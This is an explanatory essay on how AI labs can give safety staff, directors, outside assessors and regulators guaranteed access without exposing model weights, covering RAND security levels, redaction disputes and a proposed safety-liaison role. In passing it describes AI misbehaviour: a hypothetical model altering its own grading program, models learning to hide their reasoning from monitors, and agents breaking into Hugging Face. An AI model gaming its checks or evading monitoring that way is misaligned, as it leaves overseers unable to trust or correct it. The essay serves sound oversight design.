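# Giving Overseers Guaranteed Access Inside AI Labs Without Exposing Model Weights

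## Why a locked-down AI lab can leave its overseers uninformed

Companies that build the most capable AI systems closely guard their model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. To stop copies from leaving, a company limits who may join certain projects, read certain documents and log in to certain machines. The same limits apply to its overseers, the people who check its risk decisions: its safety staff and directors, outside assessors and government regulators.

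Several designs try to inform overseers without moving the model weights. Access is guaranteed when the company cannot refuse, delay or narrow it at will without a known consequence. Voluntary policies often don't meet that standard. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which compares how AI companies manage risk, the Future of Life Institute (2026) found that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

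### Why nobody can undo a theft

A large language model turns a question into an answer by running the text through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers used in those calculations, which are called the weights. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best systems of its day, take up terabytes of storage.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on the weights because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model, namely computing power, data and improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, but to run a stolen model must know its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and have some computing power, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a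 cent for about 750 words.

A company can't revoke stolen model weights the way it can change a leaked password, and anyone who has the file can make more copies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would face none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models safely.

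The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The two statements are compatible if leaks don't count as thefts, though the distinction makes little difference to whether the weights can be recovered.

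### How companies keep the weights in

An AI lab first gathers all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, because most other controls depend on this step. It then cuts the number of people who can access those systems. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should keep access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

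Under multi-party authorization, employees who keep access cannot carry out a sensitive operation alone, so a thief has to corrupt or deceive at least two people. Staff also work through software that passes questions to the model and returns its answers but never gives them the weights file.

Limits on outgoing data rely on the weights being very large. If a company capped the connection out of its secure cluster at 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take almost four months to get through, leaving a long time for somebody to notice. A 200-kilobyte report of test results would take two seconds. These figures are only an illustration, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether such caps work without hurting legitimate use. But the difference in size matters for oversight because the information an overseer needs to take out is usually tiny compared with the weights a thief wants.

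Compartmentalization is the security measure that affects overseers most directly. It means dividing a company so that each person sees only the projects and data their work requires. Governments use it to protect state secrets, and RAND's highest security level calls for protection equivalent to what the US government gives Top Secret and "Sensitive Compartmented Information". With compartments, a bribed employee or hacked laptop exposes one project instead of the whole company. But a compartment normally hides much more than the weights, including plans, test results, internal discussions and sometimes the project's existence.

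### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted these protections into five levels, each defined by the attacker a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and wholly untargeted attacks | Access controls and an access log for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights on servers only; monitoring of copies across the network |
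| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; multi-party authorization; interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies | Limits on output rate built into hardware; vetting of investors and others with influence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

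The top level, SL5, is much harder to reach than the level below it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposal for putting SL5 into practice, describes the attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and claimed only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most of these operations.

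In 2026 the leading companies appear to be around the middle of the scale. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the claim. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, gave the same assessment on the record, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies slightly higher, broadly at SL3. These are all outside estimates, so Anthropic's own admission probably deserves more weight. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic conceded in its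 August 2026 risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers who use advanced techniques.

So companies have good reason to tighten security further. Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees may see. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarises an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has already begun to train sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. If this continues, the strongest models will be the ones that the fewest people inside the company can examine.

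To a security officer, an overseer is one more way for attackers to get in. RAND lists 38 methods that attackers could use to steal weights, including placing a candidate in a job, putting pressure on the organisation and using access that the organisation itself approved. A spy on the board or in an assessor's office could do all three. The worry is reasonable, and the security team will reject an access design that ignores it.

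### A restricted project

A hypothetical company trains a new model for its own research. It admits forty people to the project and puts the work on an isolated cluster. It leaves out the safety team because nobody on that team needs the model for their daily work.

Three months in, the model starts to score unusually well on programming tests. An engineer finds that in some runs the model altered the program that grades its answers. The team repairs the grading program, the scores fall a little, and training continues. The project's leader then writes a two-page report telling the board that the work is on schedule, programming scores are above target, and no security incident has occurred. All of these statements are true, and the directors approve the model for use by the company's engineers.

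The safety team hears of the model a week after the vote. It would have asked whether the model also interferes with other checks, and wanted an answer before the model touched the company's code. An outside assessor has a contract to test models before public release, but the company plans no release, so nobody contacts the assessor. The regulator receives a filing drafted from the same two pages.

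No weights left the cluster, and the project was a success by the standard of RAND's levels. Nobody lied, either. The leader left out the grading problem, as with other bugs, because the team had fixed it. But every overseer relied on the account of this one person, whose schedule and reputation were at stake in the decision.

The market would soon expose a badly behaved model only if the model reached customers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes as its primary use case a company close to fully automating its AI research, and predicts that such a company will get more of its models' value from internal research than from sales. Outsiders might then get access to the most consequential models late or never.

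### What each overseer decides

Safety staff decide which tests a model must undergo, whether the results cross a danger threshold in the company's policy, and when to recommend a halt. In the hypothetical case, they needed to learn early that the model existed and then test it.

Directors approve or stop the company's largest risks and can replace its chief executive. They rarely test anything themselves, so they depend on what others show them. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in late 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the long and costly first stage of training, until at least January over safety and security concerns. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on security by then, according to UA.News. To judge whether progress is satisfactory, a director needs the underlying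 measurements, including some from someone other than the person who wants to start training.

Outside assessors judge whether a company's claims are accurate and decide what to tell the public or the government about them, which is hard to do from published documents alone. Daily Sabah reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

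Regulators decide whether a company has met its legal duties and what happens if it has not. Their powers differ by country, and for frontier AI many exist only as proposals. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) draws on seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to sketch what a strong AI security regulator could do. It would review security plans, inspect sites in person, run its own penetration tests, impose graduated penalties and ultimately suspend operations. Amodei's essay goes further and proposes letting a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

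None of these decisions requires the overseer to own a copy of the weights.

### Knowing, examining and copying

Security rules often treat knowing about an asset, examining it and copying it as the same act. Knowing means learning that a project or model exists, what it is for, what stage it has reached and who is in charge. Examining means questioning the model, reading test results and records, or interviewing staff, all under the company's control. Copying means taking the asset somewhere the company does not control.

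A single access list tends to control both who can learn about a project and who may get close to the model weights. An officer who wants to prevent the weights from being copied therefore keeps the list short, which unintentionally leaves overseers uninformed.

A lab can let people use or read sensitive material without letting them copy it or making it public. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the whole file, which makes it possible to build interfaces that resist copying. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report on its models, it removed some passages from the public version but showed them to an internal review team and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the removals were appropriate.

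In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few people at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software call a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights, so the separation between using a model and copying it held. But for about two weeks, Mythos Preview could be reached this way without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Access can therefore do harm even when nobody copies the weights, and it needs its own limits.

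The acts also overlap. Someone who can query a model without limit can use the answers to train an imitation, so RAND recommends capping the number of queries per set of credentials. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to copy algorithmic insights, the methods that make models better or cheaper. An overseer's access therefore has to fit the kind of secret involved.

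Eight designs try to permit knowing and examining while they prevent copying:

- A cleared safety liaison is a member of the safety function whom the company admits to a restricted project in order to oversee it.
- An embedded assessor belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the company, with access to its internal systems.
- Controlled examination lets an overseer test a model on machines that the company controls and leave with the results alone.
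- A read-only dashboard shows overseers the current training runs and deployment decisions without letting them change anything.
- A tamper-evident log records who has touched the weights and the training systems, in a form that reveals any later change or deletion.
- A notice rule obliges the company to tell overseers about a new model before its own staff begin to use it.
- A standard board report gives directors the same set of risk measurements every time, whichever ones a project's leader would have picked.
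- An independent technical adviser answers to the board instead of to management and helps directors to question what they receive.

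## What overseers need to know and what must stay locked

To inform overseers without exposing its model weights, a company has to decide whether to show each item or lock it away. It can ask two questions about each one.

Information is decision-relevant if a different answer would change what an overseer approves, stops, asks or reports. In the hypothetical restricted project, the fact that the model altered its own grading program is decision-relevant because the directors might have postponed their vote if they had known. A programming score two points higher or lower would not have affected their decision. Relevance is judged before anyone knows the answer, so a clean result from a bioweapons test is decision-relevant because a bad one would have stopped the release.

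An asset is sensitive if a copy of it would itself do harm. A test result that makes a company look careless may drive away customers, but it isn't sensitive, because nobody can use it to run a model or break into a network. Commercial harm is harder to classify. When a method that improves AI in general leaks, the company that invented it clearly loses, but RAND says it is highly contested whether society does too. Companies will tend to count all such losses as harm, but overseers don't have to agree.

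Here is roughly how twelve things that an AI company holds fare on the two tests:

| Item | Could it change a decision? | Would a copy do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hardly. Overseers act on what the model does | Yes. Whoever has them can run the model |
| Architecture, the arrangement of the model's calculations | Sometimes, if it lets the model reason without leaving readable text | Yes. It helps rivals, and thieves who hold stolen weights |
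| Training methods | Sometimes, if they teach the model to hide its intentions | Yes, and one page may be enough |
| Results of danger tests | Yes. They show whether a model crosses a threshold | Little, unless they include dangerous instructions |
| Reasoning transcripts | Yes. They may show a model planning to deceive | Yes, in bulk. A rival could train on them |
| Training environments | Yes. They may reward cheating | Yes. A rival could train on them |
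| Incident reports | Yes. They show which safeguards failed | Some, until the company repairs the flaw |
| Compute plans | Yes. They show how soon a stronger model may arrive | Some, mostly commercial |
| Access records | Yes. They show who has touched the weights | Some. They name the people worth bribing |
| Rules of the monitoring system | Yes. They show what it would miss | Yes. An intruder could avoid detection |
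| Safety policies and lines of authority | Yes. They show who can stop a project | Almost none |
| Customer data | Rarely | Yes. It exposes the customers |

Most of these items are both relevant to overseers and sensitive to some degree, so a company can't simply show what is relevant and lock what is sensitive. But it can often answer an overseer's question without handing over the underlying file. For example, it can say whether anyone outside the approved list has opened the weights without sharing the full access record, which a spy could use to decide whom to approach. Questions about architecture can work the same way. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, which would give it room to reason unseen. Anthropic could answer that without sharing a design document.

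Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort similar material into four categories. Structural information includes governance frameworks, safety policies and organisation charts. Procedural information includes internal reports, system documentation and the design of controls. Operational information includes staff interviews, incident records and internal test results. Technical information includes model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, codebases and infrastructure. Gomez and colleagues argue that technical information lets auditors give better assurance but raises the security risk. Their options for managing that risk include tiered access, closed "clean rooms" for sensitive material, and limits on how long and how fast an auditor may read.

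These categories are useful for planning an audit, but they would make poor access tiers because the technical category includes both evaluation results and source code. If a company locked the whole category, overseers would lose access to evaluation results they badly need, even though those results would be of little use to thieves.

### Size protects weights but not ideas

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (10^12 bytes). A report of roughly 30,000 words takes up about 200 kilobytes (2 × 10^5 bytes).

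10^12 ÷ (2 × 10^5) = 5 × 10^6

The weights are therefore five million times larger than the report. Smuggling them out in report-sized pieces, one a day, would take almost 14,000 years. A limit on outgoing data would still work if a thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size and the company let overseers take out ten times as much, because the weights would still be 125,000 times too large.

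The same limit does not protect algorithmic insights. A page of text is about three kilobytes, so a 200-kilobyte report could hold more than 60 pages of trade secrets. Often an insight can leak without any file being moved. Participants in a RAND workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Size still partly protects bulky insights, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code.

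A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model. Using a stolen method takes computing power, data and engineers, but a thief who has those can apply it to every later model. By RAND's figures, better methods have roughly tripled effective computing power each year. So a company has reason to worry about what an assessor remembers, even if the assessor carries nothing out.

### RAND's insight security levels

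RAND drew up five insight security levels for such ideas, ISL1 to ISL5, with help from 20 experts. Each is meant to stop the same attacker as the level with the same number on RAND's scale for weights, and the levels are again cumulative. A company also has to secure its weights, since they can reveal some of the methods behind them, but it may choose different levels for the two. RAND gives the example of a company at level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

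The right-hand column below draws out what the measures would mean for an overseer who got no exemption.

| Level | Some of the measures that the level adds | Consequence for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal testing; intrusion detection | Almost none |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; protection for whistleblowers | Has to ask for research documents, but staff have a protected way to raise concerns |
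| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | Needs a place on every list, and has to know that a compartment exists in order to ask |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; access in pairs or teams; exit screening; review of publications | Cannot work alone or take notes out unchecked |
| ISL5 | Isolated and shielded facilities; vetted staff only; nobody works in more than one top compartment | Cannot compare the most sensitive projects in person |

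The ISL5 rule against working in two top compartments is the hardest to reconcile with oversight, because overseers often need to compare projects. One project may build a model that is good at breaking into computers while another gives models more freedom to act alone, and the danger comes from combining the two. A company could put a separate overseer in each compartment and let them report their findings, but not methods, to a colleague outside. RAND already asks for an independent security assessment of each compartment at ISL4, so an examiner with access to a single compartment would fit its scheme.

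### The case for compatibility

The argument that overseers can do their work while the assets stay locked has three premises:

1. Overseers' decisions rest on claims about an asset, and these people do not need the asset itself.
2. Someone can check those claims without taking a copy.
3. The check reveals little that would do harm.

If all three hold for an asset, the company has no good security reason to refuse the check. They hold fairly well for weights, but methods and training material are more difficult.

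### Decisions rest on claims

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains a good sample of such claims. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its judgement to depend on, and asked whether Anthropic could confirm each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, and nothing on the checklist required a copy of the weights.

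But a checklist covers only what its writers thought to ask, so a company can answer every question truthfully without disclosing its worst problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters reported that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps. Investigators in that position have to look through raw material before they know which claims matter.

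### Checking a claim without a copy

One item on the 2025 checklist concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report.

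METR still depended on Anthropic to inspect the evidence on its behalf. It was able to interview only one employee who had not seen Anthropic's answers, so the fact that it noticed no substantial inconsistency is weak evidence that the answers were accurate. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as extra computation. Training records and more interviews would have helped with these problems, but a copy of the weights would not.

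From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked at Anthropic with data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. So overseers seem able to check important claims without a copy of the model weights, provided they see the records behind those claims.

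### What a check gives away

The result of a danger test reveals very little. Whether a model crossed the threshold is a single bit of information, and a rival would mostly learn how far behind it is even from a full table of scores.

Reasoning transcripts are a harder case. An overseer who wants to know whether a model planned to deceive has to read the transcript itself, because a summary may leave out the sentence that matters. But transcripts in bulk can be used to train other models. RAND lists distillation from reasoning models, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, among the innovations behind the cheap and capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

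An overseer needs to search all the transcripts but take away only a few excerpts, far fewer than a rival would need. The search can run on the company's machines. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigation involved so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Such agents can also work on site, so that the company has to review only the excerpts that leave. That review is necessary because a single transcript can expose a customer's data or a training trick.

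Training environments are harder still. An environment is a simulated task together with a program that grades the model's attempts, and the overseer needs to know whether the grader rewards cheating. Whoever checks this has to read the grader's code or watch many attempts, and so learns how the company builds its tasks and can't unlearn it. METR wants this access anyway. Mother Jones quotes its view that independent experimenters would ideally have what an employee studying similar questions has, including training code and simulation tools. OpenAI has agreed to part of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise to provide source code and training data where an evaluation needs them.

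A narrower check would reveal less. The company could run a fixed set of cheating attempts through its graders and show the overseer only how many earned a reward. But a grader could pass this check and still reward kinds of cheating that aren't in the set, and cheating that nobody foresaw is the main worry.

Checking training environments and methods, then, does reveal harmful information, at least to the person doing it. Protecting that information depends on the person's discretion, and the argument is then about what they may publish.

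### The October 2026 dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past that demand.

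The companies feared that assessors who worked inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the assessors, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable. When RAND extended its list of attack methods from weights to insights, one of the six it added was former employees, and its workshop participants consistently ranked threats involving people first. An assessor who moves between competing labs poses much the same risk. Assessors are also targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

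A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what labs consider crucial intellectual property. If a new training method doubles the pace of progress, the method is both the trade secret and the reason to worry. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter from evaluators demanding independent control of findings.

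Anthropic replied that the story did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to conclude and publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that redacting confidential information is its standard practice and that evaluators may disclose whether there were major redactions.

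These positions are closer than they sound, since hardly anyone thinks an assessor should publish a training recipe. But a company's right to remove confidential information becomes editorial control if the company alone decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The main issues are who defines the categories of confidential information and whether readers are told when something has been left out.

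### The redaction rights that Anthropic and OpenAI settled on

A redaction right lets an AI company remove defined kinds of information from an evaluator's published report. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators with different rights. METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators need approval to publish.

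Accounts differ on how the protected categories are treated. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details. According to the longer Reuters story, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR altogether. This matters because an assessor needs to have read a passage to judge whether removing it changes the overall impression.

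On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms vary by assessor, and Apollo's are the most detailed of those quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called a company attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo may tell its readers so.

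Anthropic's right to redact METR's reports is narrower on paper than OpenAI's right to redact Apollo's, because it names categories. OpenAI can redact "confidential information", which could cover nearly everything an assessor sees inside a company. Its promise not to redact a finding for being unfavourable is welcome but hard to enforce, since most embarrassing evidence inside a company is also confidential. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property.

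### Disclosing what a redaction affects

METR tries to limit the damage from redactions by telling readers whether its conclusions depend on anything they can't see. In its 2025 review, at Anthropic's request, METR judged the company's redactions by four criteria: their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, covering details such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and METR judged them reasonable. It asked for a summary of one redacted point, how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between models, and the company added some detail to the public version.

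METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put far more strain on the practice. METR states at the top that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the secret. Infobae reports that METR conceded the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

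Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. The argument is serious because faster progress elsewhere would worsen the risk METR was measuring, but it would also justify hiding almost any evidence about why progress is fast. METR did this work under an older arrangement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it is weak evidence of how well October's narrower redaction categories will hold up.

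Some details could inform the public without giving any method away. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had read that version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rival can't learn how to go faster from an estimate and its margin of error, and publishing them would have let outsiders ask about the threshold in August instead of November.

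METR's practice also has gaps. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions redactions only if METR considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective, and some supporting details were removed without a note. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that it relied substantially on non-public evidence. If a company leaves evidence out of its first draft, there is no redaction for METR to comment on. Assessors may also hold back. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack.

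Directors and regulators could read the unredacted report instead of the public version. McCandlish's objection is that competitors would read the evidence, which gives Anthropic little reason to withhold the full report from its own board or from a regulator bound to secrecy.

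## Cleared safety staff inside restricted projects

In the hypothetical restricted project, an engineer found that the model had altered its own grading program, but the safety team heard of the model only after the board had voted. A liaison working in the project on the safety team's behalf would have been there when the engineer found this.

The engineer may have cared a great deal about safety, but the project's leader set the engineer's tasks, and nobody had asked the engineer to tell anyone outside the project. The security officer was watching for assets leaving the cluster, and none did. A reviewer visiting the week before the vote would have seen a repaired grading program and good scores. A liaison is there on ordinary days, has the job of noticing such problems, and answers to someone outside the project.

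Some AI companies have company-wide safety roles with related duties. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy assigned a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the company carries out the policy. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework relied on a Safety Advisory Group to review test results and advise the company's leaders on safeguards. The existence of these roles doesn't show whether any safety staff work inside the most restricted projects.

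### Setting up the role

A company that wanted a liaison in every restricted project could proceed like this:

1. No restricted project starts without a liaison. The people who run the computing cluster enforce the rule by refusing to open an access list that lacks a liaison's name.
2. The security team vets the liaison as strictly as the project's own researchers. It may turn down a candidate, and the safety function then nominates another, but it may not leave the place empty.
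3. The project admits the liaison to its meetings, message channels, training records and test results. The liaison questions the model through the same copy-resistant software that the researchers use, and never needs the weights file.
4. The liaison reports to a manager in the safety function, who sets the liaison's objectives and writes the appraisal. The project's leader may comment on the appraisal but doesn't decide it.
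5. The liaison may take a concern to one named director without asking permission. The company clears this director before the project starts, because an urgent concern can't wait for a background check.
6. The liaison's pay and tenure do not depend on the project's success or its leader's goodwill. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to keep quiet. (Protection from dismissal matters for every kind of overseer.)
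7. A deputy goes through the same vetting at the same time, keeps up with the project, and takes over when the liaison is ill or on leave.

Adding a liaison and a deputy to a project of forty people increases the number who know its secrets by 5%. Staffing is the larger burden. One liaison could cover several ordinary projects, but under RAND's strictest level nobody may work in more than one top compartment, so each such compartment would need its own liaison and deputy.

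### NASA's technical authorities

NASA has given a similar role formal powers. Its technical authorities are people with delegated power to judge a project's engineering, safety or health risks independently of the managers who run it. NASA (2013) traces these roles, and its protection for dissenting opinions, to the findings of the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, in which seven astronauts died.

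NASA (2024) set detailed rules for technical authorities in a directive that ran until December 2025. Technical authorities get their funding from outside the project, and managers at their home centre sign their appraisals. They sit on the project's control boards and take part in its daily work. The project needs their formal concurrence for any decision that would leave some risk to safety or to the mission's success. If the risk falls on people, those people or their spokespersons must consent too.

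Any member of the team, including a technical authority, can raise a formal dissent if they disagree with the project's manager. When time permits, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations. The dissent goes to managers at least two levels above the original decision. The dissenter gets a documented answer and can appeal up to the head of the agency.

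The manager may still go ahead "at risk" while the appeal continues, as long as the next level up hears about it. An AI company could allow this exception for most training, since it can usually stop a run and go back to an earlier saved version. But it should wait for the appeal to end before deploying a model internally, because a model that has spent a week working on the company's code may already have done the damage.

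NASA's technical authorities are also less independent than their funding suggests. The project manager must approve the project's engineering authority, who also leads its engineering and so judges work that is partly their own. The safety authority is a better model for a liaison, because the safety director at the home centre appoints them in consultation with NASA's chief of safety. These rules show that a large technical organisation can write most of the liaison's powers into its ordinary procedures, though they don't prove that the role prevents accidents.

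### The control room of an investment bank

NASA's rules are less useful for handling secrecy. Safety staff outside a restricted project still have to run tests and write risk assessments, so the liaison must be able to share some information with them.

Investment banks face a version of this problem. One department may know that a client is about to buy a competitor while another department trades the competitor's shares. A 1988 US law requires brokers to have procedures to prevent misuse of such knowledge. Many firms use a control room, a group in the compliance department that sees information from both departments. Pinedo (2012), in *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, explains that the team working on a deal reports it to the control room, which judges whether the news would matter to investors and whether to put the company on a monitoring list.

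The NASD, then a self-regulatory body for American securities dealers, agreed with the New York Stock Exchange on minimum rules for watch lists and restricted lists (NASD 1991). A watch list goes to few people and generally bans nothing, but the compliance department closely checks trades in the securities on it. A restricted list usually goes to the whole firm and names the securities employees may not trade or recommend. The firm need not record why it added a security to either list, but it must record the name of a contact person who knows the reason and can explain it to a regulator.

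A liaison could send colleagues something close to a restricted list. They would learn what to do and who is answerable for the instruction, but not the secret behind it.

But people can often guess the secret from a question. Staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, visited 23 firms for *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990). They found that bankers who needed a research analyst's help tried to ask without revealing the purpose, but often failed. An analyst who hears merger rumours about a company, and then gets a question about it from the bank's own deal-makers, can infer that the bank is working on a deal. Unexplained actions can also reveal the secret. A few firms cancelled employees' trades in watch-list securities without giving a reason, which the staff thought was probably a clear tip in itself.

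When a disguised question won't work, the bank brings the analyst "over the wall". The analyst learns the secret and counts as a temporary member of the banking department for monitoring purposes. NASD required firms to record the analyst's name and department, the date, the company concerned and the person who asked. A liaison who needs a specialist's opinion could use the same procedure, which is quicker than admitting the specialist to the whole project and safer than hinting at the secret.

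### Rewording a finding

Suppose the restricted project has begun to reward its model for keeping its written reasoning short, using transcripts of long programming tasks. The liaison's private note amounts to "the project uses method X on data Y". The liaison can't send this to the safety team because both the method and the data are trade secrets.

The company's last risk assessment assumed that staff would catch a model planning sabotage by reading its reasoning. The liaison thinks the model now writes out too little of its reasoning for this to work, and tells the safety team that "a safeguard assumed in our last risk assessment no longer holds". That sentence is enough for the team to withdraw the assessment and ask the board to postpone any approval that relied on it.

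But the team can't tell from the reworded sentence which safeguard failed, or whether it failed completely, so it can't design a replacement or warn another project that uses the same method. It also has to take the liaison's judgement on trust, because the rewording leaves out the details in the private note that a colleague could have examined and disputed. Perhaps short reasoning would still reveal sabotage plainly enough, and a specialist in monitoring would have spotted the liaison's mistake.

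A standard form would recover some of this. The liaison could use it to state which assumption has failed, for which models, how sure the liaison is, who else has seen the evidence, and which decisions should wait. For example, the liaison might write that staff should treat monitoring of written reasoning as unreliable for this project's models, that the deputy has read the evidence and agrees, and that nobody should approve internal deployment based on the old assessment.

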